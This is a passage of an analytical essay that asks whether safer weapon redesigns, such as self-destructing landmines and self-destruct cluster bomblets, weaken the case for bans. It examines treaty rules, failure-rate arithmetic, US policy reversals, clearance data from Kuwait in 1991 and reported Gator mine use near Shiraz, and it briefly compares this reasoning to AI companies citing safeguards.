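# Safer versions of dangerous technologies as an argument against banning them: weapons cases and AI

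## The argument for a safer version, and how to test it

In February 2004 the United States announced that after 2010 it would lay only landmines that destroy themselves after a set time and, if that fails, stop working when their battery runs down. It offered this policy instead of joining the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright.

A safer version of a contested technology is a redesign that keeps its function but reduces the harm for which people want it banned. The self-destructing mine is one example. Defenders of cluster bombs, rubber bullets, hydrogen bombs and autonomous weapons have also offered safer versions, and AI companies reason in much the same way when they cite safeguards as grounds for releasing a risky model. The reasoning is similar across these cases, but how far anyone can check the claimed reduction in harm varies greatly.

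Three treaties form the legal background. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through a set of protocols. According to the US Department of War's (2025) summary, its amended mines protocol allows armies to scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance only if the mines self-destruct and have a backup that makes them inoperable. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer any anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions took the same approach to weapons that scatter small explosive charges, known as submunitions or bomblets. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) describes this convention as inspired by the mine ban.

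### The premises

Written out, the argument for a safer version needs five premises:

1. The harm that motivates the ban comes from one feature of the technology.
2. The new version removes that feature well enough.
3. The new version will replace the old one.
4. People will not use the new version so much more, or so much less carefully, that the gain is lost.
5. Others can check that it performs as its makers claim.

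The conclusion is that a ban is unnecessary.

The US government's *Landmine Policy White Paper* (2004) follows this pattern closely. It attributes the danger of mines mainly to persistence, meaning that they stay lethal after the fighting ends, and concludes that mines that disable themselves contribute little to the problem.

If the harm has several sources, even a redesign that works perfectly leaves some of it in place. Human Rights Watch (2004) made this objection in a position paper issued on the day of the announcement. It argued that aircraft and artillery usually scatter self-destructing mines by the thousand, so nobody can map or fence the minefield, and civilians inside it face mines that go off unpredictably.

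Whether a safer version removes the feature "well enough" is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold for the failure rate, the share of units that do not work as designed. The CCW mines protocol, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, allows a 10 percent failure rate for self-destruction. Whether that is good enough depends on how many mines an army lays and who later walks over the ground.

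A safer version of a technology increases total harm if it is added to the old version instead of replacing it. The United States promised to give up its own persistent mines, so self-destructing mines would replace them in its arsenal. But Human Rights Watch complained that no government promoting self-destructing mines had also proposed an immediate ban on persistent ones, so worldwide the two kinds would exist side by side.

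Checking matters most when a treaty bans a type of weapon but makes an exception for a defined variant. Any mine in a warehouse violates a total ban, but if some mines are exempt, an inspector has to test a sample to find out whether the safety mechanism works. Good results for one country's mines are also weak evidence about another country's copies. Technical experts cited by Human Rights Watch expected less sophisticated production to push failure rates well above 10 percent.

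The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Even if all five are true, they show only that the new version does less harm than the old one. Someone who wants a ban is comparing the new version with a world in which most states have given up both.

### The arithmetic

For weapons that leave unexploded units behind, a short formula connects the premises:

*total harm = units used × (harm at the time of use + failure rate × later harm per failed unit)*

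Harm at the time of use means the deaths and injuries a weapon causes when it works as intended, averaged here over all units used. A dud is a unit that did not explode as designed and remains where it fell.

If an army fires 10,000 units of a hypothetical weapon with a field failure rate of 10 percent, it leaves 1,000 duds. A redesign that cuts the rate to 1 percent reduces that to 100. But if the army then fires 100,000 units because the weapon now seems acceptable, it again leaves 1,000 duds and causes ten times as much harm at the time of use.

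To compare total casualties, suppose, again with invented numbers, that every 100 units used cause one casualty at the time of use and every ten duds cause one later.

| Scenario | Units used | Duds | Casualties at the time of use | Later casualties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Safer version replaces it | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Safer version, ten times the use | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
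| Both versions, 10,000 of each | 20,000 | 1,100 | 200 | 110 | 310 |
| Ban that halves use of the old version | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Cutting the failure rate by 90 percent cuts total harm by only 45 percent, because duds caused only half of the harm. Total harm returns to 200 if use rises from 10,000 units to about 18,200, far less than a tenfold increase. If harm at the time of use were five times as large, the break-even point would fall to about 11,800 units, an increase of less than a fifth. A ban that half of all users ignore leaves slightly less harm than full replacement, provided that the states that obey it do not turn to something equally harmful.

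For mines, the failure rate starts near 100 percent, because a persistent mine stays armed by design and every mine that nobody has set off or removed counts as a failed unit. Even a mediocre self-destruct mechanism that fails one time in ten therefore cuts the number of live mines left behind by a factor of about ten. An objection based on numbers alone would succeed on later harm only if armies laid roughly ten times as many mines as before. That is a large increase, but modern equipment makes it less far-fetched. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that one US Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres, and that the Army is testing an autonomous version.

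### Offsetting use

Offsetting use occurs when people use more of a technology, or use it less carefully, because they believe it is safer. In the formula, extra use raises the number of units, and less careful use raises the harm each unit does.

The best-known evidence comes from car safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by taking more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarised the claim as saying that extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them, and countered it with several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in data over time, but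 the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the field and reported that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour, but had used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers respond. Peltzman's later view, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, was that critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

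Some offset is likely, and in cars it probably cancels only part of the safety gain. It is unclear how well this carries over to weapons. A driver who speeds up because the car has airbags still bears some of the added risk, whereas a commander who lays more mines because they self-destruct bears almost none of the later harm, which falls on the people who live there afterwards. That would suggest a larger offset for mines. But armies lay mines for military reasons, and making mines safer does not by itself create more places worth mining.

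For mines, the claim is still a prediction. Human Rights Watch wrote that some nations "might compensate" for a mine's short life by laying more mines or by mining the same area repeatedly, but gave no measurements. There is better evidence that governments loosen the rules when they believe a version is safer. In December 2025 the Department of War issued an interim policy that lets US commanders use self-destructing mines without any express geographic limits, reasoning that such mines "do not pose a long-term hazard". Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the previous policy as more restrictive. The new policy does not show that commanders use more mines, and it still reserves them for major contingencies and other exceptional circumstances.

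### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on the formula, and each covers a different part of it.

Failure rates are easiest to measure in proving-ground tests, because the testers know exactly how many units they started with. The US government reported more than 67,000 tests of self-destructing mines, under shock, vibration, extreme temperatures and exposure to chemicals, without one failure of the self-destruct mechanism. By the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials), a true failure rate above about 1 in 22,000 is very unlikely under the conditions tested. That may not hold in the field, where some cluster bomblets have failed far more often than in tests. Tests also can't show how many mines an army will lay, or where.

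Clearance records count what deminers find in the ground. If the army discloses how many units it fired, the two numbers give a field failure rate. Without that disclosure, a low count could mean either reliable mechanisms or light use. Figures for land "released" to civilians are weaker evidence, because land can be released without physical clearance. According to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the campaign coalition ICBL-CMC, almost 80 percent of the land released in 2024 was land that states cancelled from their lists on the basis of gathered information, without using clearance tools. Clearance records can also miss mined areas. Nigeria, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania each reported that they had finished clearing their territory and later found more mined areas. Such areas are often discovered because somebody has been hurt.

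Casualty registers count the people harmed, which is the outcome everyone in the dispute ultimately cares about. The 2026 edition of the same survey, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives, about 84 percent of them civilians. But these totals change a good deal as information comes in. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, and by November the figure was 1,891. According to the Monitor's *How many people were injured or killed by mines*, the world total for 2016 rose from 8,605 to 9,437 within a year of publication. Coverage was very poor in earlier years. The Monitor's *Victim Assistance Data Collection* classed only 8 percent of 2006 casualties as coming under complete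 data collection. It also noted that some countries did not distinguish between types of device, and such data cannot show whether the redesign worked because they do not separate self-destructing mines from other explosives.

Hospital studies add detail about where on the body people were wounded, how severely, and how often the wounds were fatal. They matter most for weapons that do their main harm at the time of use. However, they leave out people who die at the scene or never seek treatment, and surgeons rarely know how many rounds the police or army fired.

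This evidence means little without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. In its 2004 white paper, the US government asked readers to imagine two minefields thirty years after they were laid. The American minefield, made up of self-destructing mines, was long gone. The other had been laid by a country that obeyed the Mine Ban Treaty, using persistent anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, and it was as deadly as ever. The government was right that states under a ban will turn to substitutes and that some substitutes are bad, but it chose a bad one for its comparison. Toombs (2026), in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, lists others that the treaty permits, including ground sensors, physical barriers, mobile patrols and munitions that a soldier sets off by command. A field of self-destructing mines looks much worse when compared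 with those.

Global casualty totals do not settle the matter either. The rise in 2025 came largely from Myanmar and Syria, which are not in the treaty, so it is weak evidence that the ban fails among its members. It is also weak evidence for redesign. ICBL-CMC reports that improvised mines have caused more casualties than any other type for almost a decade, and the armed groups that build them are unlikely to fit a reliable self-destruct fuze.

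### The technological fix

Disputes over particular weapons rest on an older disagreement about whether engineering can substitute for changing how people behave. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) recounts how Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. A technological fix solves a social problem, or makes it easier to solve, without first requiring people to change their attitudes. One of the examples in Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) was the safer car, which he credited to Ralph Nader. Building safer cars, he argued, reduces traffic deaths more quickly than teaching everybody to drive carefully. He reasoned that persuading millions of people to behave differently is slow and uncertain, while a new device needs the agreement of relatively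 few.

The best general argument for a safer version of a weapon is that it can win over states that would never accept a ban. In *Why A Global Ban On Land Mines Won't Work*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Hillen (1997) observed that ten states, including Russia and China, had abstained from a UN resolution calling for a mine ban. They argued that a ban would disarm the countries willing to obey it and have no effect on the worst users. They wanted a treaty against mines that do not self-destruct, which the United States could join with little military disadvantage.

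Critics answer that a fix of this kind treats one symptom. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, quoted in the Taipei Times (2004), said that the United States stood alone in believing "there can be a technological solution to the global land-mine problem". Weinberg had already conceded much of this, writing that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. His chief example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large wars less likely but had left a fragile peace. He proposed to remedy this with more technology, in the form of civil defence. He concluded, fairly modestly, that such fixes widen the options and give people more time.

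For mines, the evidence is mixed on whether a safer version wins over reluctant states. The United States changed its own arsenal, and the Department of War kept the commitment against persistent mines in 2025 even while it loosened other limits. But Human Rights Watch says that poorer states with only ordinary mines would not consider giving them up while richer ones kept an advanced kind, and that there would have been no ban treaty if self-destructing mines had been acceptable. Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban, but the figures on membership and stockpiles broadly support its account. The treaty has 162 members, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now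 left. Toombs notes that some advocates of withdrawal argue that self-destructing mines have made a total ban too rigid.

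## Landmines that destroy themselves

The case for exempting self-destructing mines from the ban depends on the reliability of a timer and a battery. Both have worked almost perfectly in tests on American proving grounds. The best evidence from a real war, Kuwait in 1991, suggests that the mines were much less reliable there, although the records are poor.

### From launch to dead battery

US forces drop these mines from aircraft, fire them in artillery shells or throw them from ground dispensers, and the mines usually lie on the surface. The sequence below comes from the Army's 1998 field manual, as quoted in *Military Operations* (2002), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

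1. At launch the mine receives two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as the spin of a shell, and the other is electronic. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock.
2. A countdown keeps the mine safe while it comes to rest and the aircraft or crew gets away.
3. When the countdown ends, the mine tests its own circuits and arms. About 0.5 percent of mines fail the test and blow up at once.
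4. The others stay live until something sets them off or their time runs out. Most systems offer three settings: 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. Each mine explodes somewhere between 80 and 100 percent of the set time, so a 4-hour mine can go off from 3 hours 12 minutes onwards, and a 15-day mine after 12 days.
5. If the mine does not explode, its battery runs down within 120 days, and without a battery it can no longer fire.

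The timed explosion, called self-destruction, removes the mine, but the loss of battery power, called self-deactivation, leaves it on the ground, still full of explosive. Nobody who finds the mine can tell by looking whether its battery is dead.

The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruction works 99.99 percent of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999 percent, based on tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years. In 2020 Pentagon officials put the chance that a US mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. A common statistical rule estimates the highest plausible failure rate as three divided by the number of tests without a failure. Under that rule, showing a rate this low by testing alone would take about 500,000 tests without a failure, more than seven times as many as the Pentagon reported. The figure must therefore rest partly on calculation, presumably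 by combining the failure rates of the two mechanisms.

According to the Army manual that GAO quotes, 2 to 5 percent of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the failure rate in the Pentagon's briefings. Under the manual, soldiers must treat any mine they find after the set self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance.

### What the 1996 protocol allows

The amended mines protocol, agreed in 1996, requires much lower reliability than the Pentagon claims for its mines. Under its technical annex, no more than 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines and only just complies could leave 1,000 unexploded on the ground after a month, of which up to 10 would still work three months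 later. The protocol therefore relies mainly on the mines' batteries running down to protect civilians.

Armies may still lay persistent anti-personnel mines by hand if they mark, fence and guard the area and clear it before they leave. The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism only as far as is feasible.

The protocol also imposes duties that apply however well the mines work. According to the Department of War's summary, US forces must record minefields and deal with the mines "without delay" once active hostilities end. They must give civilians effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it. The treaty accepts self-destructing mines, but the duty to deal with mines after hostilities covers them too.

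### US policy since 1996

According to the Pentagon, every US self-destructing mine since 1970 has used the same design for both mechanisms. But US policy on these mines has reversed five times since the late 1990s, so advances in that design can't explain the reversals.

President Clinton's June 1996 directive restricted the Army's persistent anti-personnel mines to Korea and mine-clearance training. Self-destructing mines stayed in general use as the official answer to the humanitarian problem. Two years later, Clinton treated them as a stopgap and ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that it could stop using all anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003.

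The Bush administration abandoned that goal with its 2004 policy. In 2014 the Obama administration renounced all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones, outside the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020 the first Trump administration again let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere, and in June 2022 President Biden returned to the Korea-only rule. USCBL-USCMC (2022), the American coalition against mines and cluster munitions, welcomed Biden's decision as a first step but objected to the Korean exception because mines on the peninsula were still causing harm.

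Biden then departed from this rule by supplying Ukraine, at its request, with anti-personnel mines in November and December 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). US officials defended the transfer by describing the mines as non-persistent, the US term for mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate. Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, which makes no exception for such mines. The redesign therefore gave the United States a reason to supply a treaty member with a weapon that member had promised to give up. Photographs and videos from 2025 increasingly indicated that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, though the scale was unclear. Ukraine also appears to be making its own, including some for drones to drop, so the US deliveries can't account for all of this use.

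The latest reversal came on 2 December 2025, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in a memo that President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. The interim policy attached to the memo lets regional commanders authorise the use of non-persistent mines and inform the secretary afterwards. It requires every activated mine, whether scattered or laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup mechanism in case that fails. These requirements are stricter than the protocol's. The services must also keep testing the reliability of both mechanisms in stored mines, and may destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe.

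One clause of the interim policy is hard to reconcile with the claim that redesign has solved the problem. The Department of War tells the services to explore mines and alternatives that "could further reduce the risk of harm to non-combatants", and lets them buy systems that a soldier can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes, which isn't possible with a mine on a timer.

Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until about 2 March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy, and had already specified that it should contain no geographic limits. It is unclear whether a permanent policy followed. In Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (3 April 2026), the group's Washington director, Sarah Yager, still asked Hegseth what the current policy was.

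### Kuwait, 1991

The 1991 Gulf War was the largest US combat use of the newer scatterable mines. The services told GAO that they had used 117,634 self-destructing mines and no persistent ones. All but 864 were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs containing both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. An Air Force Gator bomb held 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines.

After the war, Kuwait's government hired contractors to clear the battlefield. The American firm Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS) took one of seven sectors, about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. It employed more than 500 people there, about 150 of them retired US military bomb-disposal experts.

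At the official failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 mines from the whole war should have failed to self-destruct. CMS reported 1,977 in its sector alone. The table compares GAO's figures for mines used in the whole war with the number CMS found. Marine artillery fired two types, ADAM and RAAM.

| Mine | Target | Used in the whole war | Found in one sector | Found as share of all used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
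| Gator BLU-92 | People | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| Gator BLU-91 | Vehicles | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| ADAM | People | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM | Vehicles | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| All types | | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The RAAM row cannot be correct, because CMS reported finding 746 RAAM mines and US forces had fired only 432. In its written reply to a draft of GAO's study, the Department of Defense cited this as its main example of why the CMS data should not be trusted. It accused CMS of misidentifying ordnance and mixing up the names of mine systems. It also complained that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and had drawn on a single war.

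The objection about RAAM is sound, but excluding all 746 of those mines still leaves 1,231, about a hundred times the number expected from the official failure rate. The ADAM figure also looks suspicious, since it would mean that at least 43 percent of those mines had failed. Excluding both artillery types leaves 1,046 Gators, just under 1 percent of all the Gators that US aircraft dropped anywhere in the war.

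Unreported mine use would not explain the 1,231 duds if only one mine in 10,000 failed. At that rate, it would take more than 12 million mines to leave that many duds, and US forces took only about 2.2 million mines of all kinds to the Gulf. Some Pentagon experts suggested to GAO that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they had reported. The records are certainly incomplete, and the Army was unsure whether it had laid two minefields of its own.

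GAO also pointed out that the Pentagon had offered no figures to replace those it rejected. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation in 1992 and thought the firm's techniques and record-keeping were thorough and accurate. A 1996 Army study had relied on the same CMS data to compare the cost of clearing a battlefield with the cost of fitting better fuzes.

It is harder to say how much worse the mines were than advertised. Multiplying the CMS count by seven would probably exaggerate the total, because US aircraft had concentrated Gators on Al Jaber airbase and the Marines had fired artillery mines just north of it. But GAO had no comparable count from the other six sectors or from Iraq. The manual's range of 2 to 5 percent would imply roughly 2,400 to 5,900 failures across the whole war, which is consistent with the CMS count.

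#### Failed mines and live mines

The official rate and the CMS count may also refer to different failures. No live mines remained after the proving-ground tests, but a clearance firm counts every mine on the ground, including duds that broke on landing or never armed. Many of those are not "hazardous duds", which are mines that have armed and could still go off.

Later US tests show how much the failure rate can exceed the hazardous dud rate. In one test of the Volcano, a mine dispenser used on the ground and from helicopters, 66 of 564 mines (12 percent) failed in some way. Of these, 24 had never armed, and only one (about 0.2 percent of all the mines tested) was a hazardous dud. In Gator tests, 1 percent of the mines did not survive hitting the ground. Of those that did, 3 percent of the anti-tank mines and 5 percent of the anti-personnel mines failed to arm. At those rates, the Gators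 dropped in 1991 would have left about 5,000 broken or unarmed mines even if every timer had worked.

That is the best defence of the Pentagon's figure, and it may explain much of the discrepancy, but some of the evidence doesn't fit. Former CMS staff told GAO that the American mines in their sector had not self-destructed as designed and that staff had treated them as hazardous. Some believed they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger, perhaps because of the desert heat, more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have been dead for months. If these witnesses identified the mines correctly, a dead battery does not always make a mine safe. Failure to arm also cannot explain why CMS found anti-personnel Gators at 13 times the rate of anti-tank ones, relative to the numbers used.

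Other test results were also worse than the official rate. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines at over 7 percent for those with a short timer and over 10 percent for those with a long one. The Army suspended one batch of ADAM mines after it failed a test. In a Gator test, an anti-tank mine failed to explode when it should have, then activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. According to field manuals, self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces, which are found in many of the places where an army might want to use them.

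GAO could not attribute any US casualties to US mines. The services recorded 1,364 American casualties in the war and attributed 81 of them to mines that were either Iraqi or of unknown type. GAO added that some of the 142 casualties from explosions with unclear causes might have involved American mines. The Department of Defense replied that there was no evidence for this, and that one could just as easily argue that unexploded ordnance had caused some of the casualties blamed on mines. The study did not cover Kuwaiti or Iraqi civilians, although the ban is chiefly meant to protect civilians.

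GAO also found no reports that the mines had killed, damaged or delayed Iraqi forces, perhaps partly because records were poor. The case for a safer version assumes that it still serves the old one's purpose, and the Gulf War provided no evidence of that either.

### Gator mines near Shiraz

In late March 2026, a month into the US-Israeli war with Iran, images appeared online of mines lying around a village outside Shiraz. Four munitions experts told the Washington Post that they were BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank component of Gator (*Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces*, as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). Three experts who spoke to the open-source investigators at Bellingcat agreed, according to CBS News (2026). The United States is the only party to the war known to have Gator. The village is about three miles from a ballistic missile site, so the mines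 may have been meant to keep mobile launchers away from their missiles.

The identification looks solid, but the casualty figures are less certain. The state news agency reported at least one death, and Iranian state television reported several. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist travelling with government representatives, photographed a bloodstain where witnesses said a 31-year-old father had died. All of these accounts come from the Iranian state or from a visit under its supervision. US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch sent Hegseth 13 questions and asked for a reply by 17 April. The questions included whether US forces had used Gator, whether they had warned civilians and whether anyone was investigating the reported deaths.

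One question was whether anti-personnel mines had fallen along with the anti-tank mines, as they would from a standard Gator bomb. The images show only anti-tank mines. Lascaris saw four mines, and four picked at random from a standard Air Force load would all be anti-tank about a third of the time, so this is only weak evidence that no anti-personnel mines fell. In November, Landmine Monitor published a list of countries with new use of anti-personnel mines. According to ABC News, the list included Iran but not the United States. That is consistent with a strike using only anti-tank mines, which the list would not cover.

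If that is what happened, the Mine Ban Treaty would not have forbidden the strike even if the United States had been a member, because the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Nor would Biden's 2022 rule, which also covered only anti-personnel mines. So there is no good reason to blame the deaths on the looser policy of December 2025.

The reported deaths are relevant to the redesign because a self-destructing mine is as dangerous as any other mine until its timer runs out. Iranian state media said that some of the mines had exploded after people handled them. The timer can also increase harm at the time of use. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that a mine of this type could "just spontaneously detonate" near somebody who did not know it was there. But with the longest Gator setting, mines that worked properly would have destroyed themselves by about the middle of April,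 while persistent anti-tank mines in the same village would still be there.

### The record of the ban

Annual casualties recorded by Landmine Monitor fell from about 9,000 in 1999, the year the Mine Ban Treaty took effect, to about 3,500 in 2013. The real fall was probably steeper, because the monitor's coverage improved over that period. Campaigners credit the treaty for the decline.

The treaty surely deserves some of the credit. It obliges members to clear their mined areas and destroy their stockpiles, and it helped secure steady donor funding for mine clearance. But wars in Angola, Sri Lanka and elsewhere also ended in this period. Armies lay fewer mines in peacetime, and people who live beside a minefield gradually learn where not to walk. Clearance teams also worked in countries that never joined the treaty. These causes are hard to separate because the end of a war often allows a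 country to join the treaty and start clearing mines.

The fall has not lasted. The Monitor counted more than 9,000 casualties in 2016 and 6,279 in 2024, according to UN News (2025). It counted 6,929 in 2025, including at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). These totals include casualties from old shells and bomblets as well as from the anti-personnel mines that the treaty bans.

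Myanmar and Syria together accounted for half of the casualties in 2025, for different reasons. In Myanmar both the army and its opponents are still laying mines. In Syria casualties rose by more than 50 percent, to 1,602, because people were returning home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. ABC News quotes one of the Monitor's researchers calling it "a post-war crisis". A self-destruct timer is meant to prevent post-war casualties like these, at least where the explosive is a factory-made mine.

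Membership of the treaty has also fallen. *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) counted 166 members. Since then, five European countries have withdrawn and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine remains a member but has declared the treaty suspended for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit (Global Rift).

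Only five of the 166 members have left, but they are the ones with the strongest military reason to want mines. Most of the others give up little by accepting the ban. The withdrawals therefore support the old complaint that a ban holds only for states that don't need the weapon. They do not show that the same five states would have stayed in a treaty that allowed only self-destructing mines.

Finland's defence forces want to buy one million anti-personnel mines from Finnish manufacturers for about 100 million euros, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that about half a dozen Finnish companies had the capacity to make them. The army was still only sounding out manufacturers in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the mines will self-destruct. Finland still belongs to the amended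 protocol, so any anti-personnel mines it scatters from a distance must self-destruct, but mines that soldiers lay by hand behind a guarded fence need not.

The mines' purpose may be more informative than their planned price of about 100 euros each, which does not settle the matter. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's military build-up along NATO's northern flank. If Finland wants to hold ground near a long border for months, mines that destroy themselves within 30 days are a poor fit unless soldiers keep replacing them. The same problem arises on the Korean Peninsula. Where a lasting barrier is needed, self-destructing mines do not do the job of the mines they are supposed to replace.

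### Long-term casualties and clearance

Supporters of the redesign claim that self-destructing mines would have prevented most postwar mine casualties. For a given minefield, the evidence supports this claim. At a 5 percent failure rate, the worst in the Army manual's range, a field of 10,000 mines would leave 500 live ones if every failed mine stayed live, which is surely too pessimistic. Persistent mines would leave nearly all 10,000. If later casualties were roughly proportional to the number of live mines, self-destruction would prevent about 95 percent of them. This conclusion would change little even if the Pentagon's claims were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

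As a claim about history, it is weaker, because it holds only for mines that armies would have been willing to replace with self-destructing ones. Redesigning factory-made mines would not have removed the danger from improvised mines or from shells and bomblets that failed to explode. Some armies that laid persistent mines would also have rejected a more complicated version that soon destroyed itself, because they wanted cheap weapons or barriers that would last for years.

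Opponents respond that armies scatter self-destructing mines in larger numbers, that armies leave them unmarked, and that someone still has to clear the ground. Some of these objections are better supported than others.

The evidence from 1991 does not support the objection about numbers. CMS reported destroying 350,000 mines of all origins in its one sector, about three times as many as US forces said they had used in the whole war. Some came from Iraqi ammunition dumps rather than the ground, but Iraq had evidently supplied huge quantities of mines without a system like Gator. US forces used only about 5 percent of the mines they had taken to the Gulf. In a joint report on lessons from the war, officers wrote that commanders had been afraid to use even scatterable mines because they might kill their own troops. This fear discouraged use, whereas the objection predicts more of it. But commanders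 in 1991 expected to advance over the same ground within days, and an army defending a fixed line would have less reason to hold back.

The opponents are largely right about marking. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and American units later moved through Gator minefields they did not know existed. Neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where its Gator minefields were or how long they would last, according to another report from the war. The Army lacked a quick way to mark large hazardous areas, so many went unmarked. An army that cannot tell its own soldiers where it has dropped mines is unlikely to do better for villagers, and the timer limits this danger but does not remove it.

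Clearance is the strongest of the three objections. US bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, which is the longest timer setting plus a 50% safety margin, and then normally blow them up by remote control. They do this because they can't rely on the timer to have worked or on the battery, which may last 120 days, to have run out.

Most of the cost of clearance comes from searching the ground, so it falls much more slowly than the number of mines. Teams around the world cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is roughly one mine for every 1,400 square metres, so deminers mostly search empty ground. If 95 percent of the mines in a field have destroyed themselves, the team still has to search the same area to find the rest, and a cautious farmer won't use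 the land until the search is finished.

Good records would reduce this cost considerably, because a team that knew where the mines fell, how many there were and when their timers ran out could search a smaller area and might safely leave some of it for later. The protocol already requires such records. In Kuwait, CMS built its own database of where it found mines, and the Pentagon's programme manager thought it "extremely useful" to the American soldiers working in the area.

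## Cluster bomblets with self-destruct fuzes

Self-destruction can help much less with cluster bomblets than with mines. A bomblet is meant to explode when it lands, and most do, so its self-destruct fuze is only a backup for the minority that fail. Supporters claimed that these fuzes brought the failure rate below 1 percent, and in 2007 some governments wanted to base the new cluster munitions treaty on that figure.

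The claim rested largely on one Israeli bomblet, the M85. Many military experts considered it the most reliable available, and at the time it was the only self-destructing bomblet with documented use in combat. Britain had fired it in Iraq in 2003 and Israel in Lebanon in 2006. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) measured its failure rate in Lebanon at about 10 percent.

### How the bomblet arms

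The M85 weighs just under 300 grams. It can pierce about 10 centimetres of armour, and its casing breaks into roughly 1,200 fragments that are likely to kill anyone within 10 to 12 metres. The artillery shell that Israel used in Lebanon carries 49 of them.

1. A time fuze in the nose of the shell fires 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the stacked bomblets out through the base.
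2. The bomblets keep the fast spin of the shell. The spin throws most of them outwards and forces a locking pin out of the way inside each fuze.
3. A ribbon unfurls from the top of the bomblet. Its drag turns the bomblet nose-down and unscrews the striker, a pin that until then holds a metal slide in place.
4. The spin moves the slide sideways until the detonator it carries sits beneath the striker. The bomblet is now armed.
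5. On impact the striker falls onto the detonator, and the bomblet explodes.

The backup starts during step 4. As the slide moves across, a small hammer lights a slow-burning powder, which should set off the detonator 15 seconds later. By then the bomblet has normally been on the ground for five to seven seconds.

So the backup works only if the bomblet has armed. A torn ribbon or a jammed slide disables both fuzes, as does a fault in the detonator they share. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that can go wrong before either fuze can work. Several come from packing many small bomblets tightly into a spinning shell. Each bomblet's fuze sits inside the base of the next, and as they fly out, one can lever against another and crimp the slot the slide must pass through. Some collide in the air, and some are hit by fragments from a neighbour that explodes early.

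### The proposal to ban only the older bomblets

Norway launched treaty talks in Oslo in February 2007, and more than 90 states had joined by the end of the year. Almost all seemed willing to ban bomblets without self-destruct fuzes, but they disagreed about the newer ones that had them.

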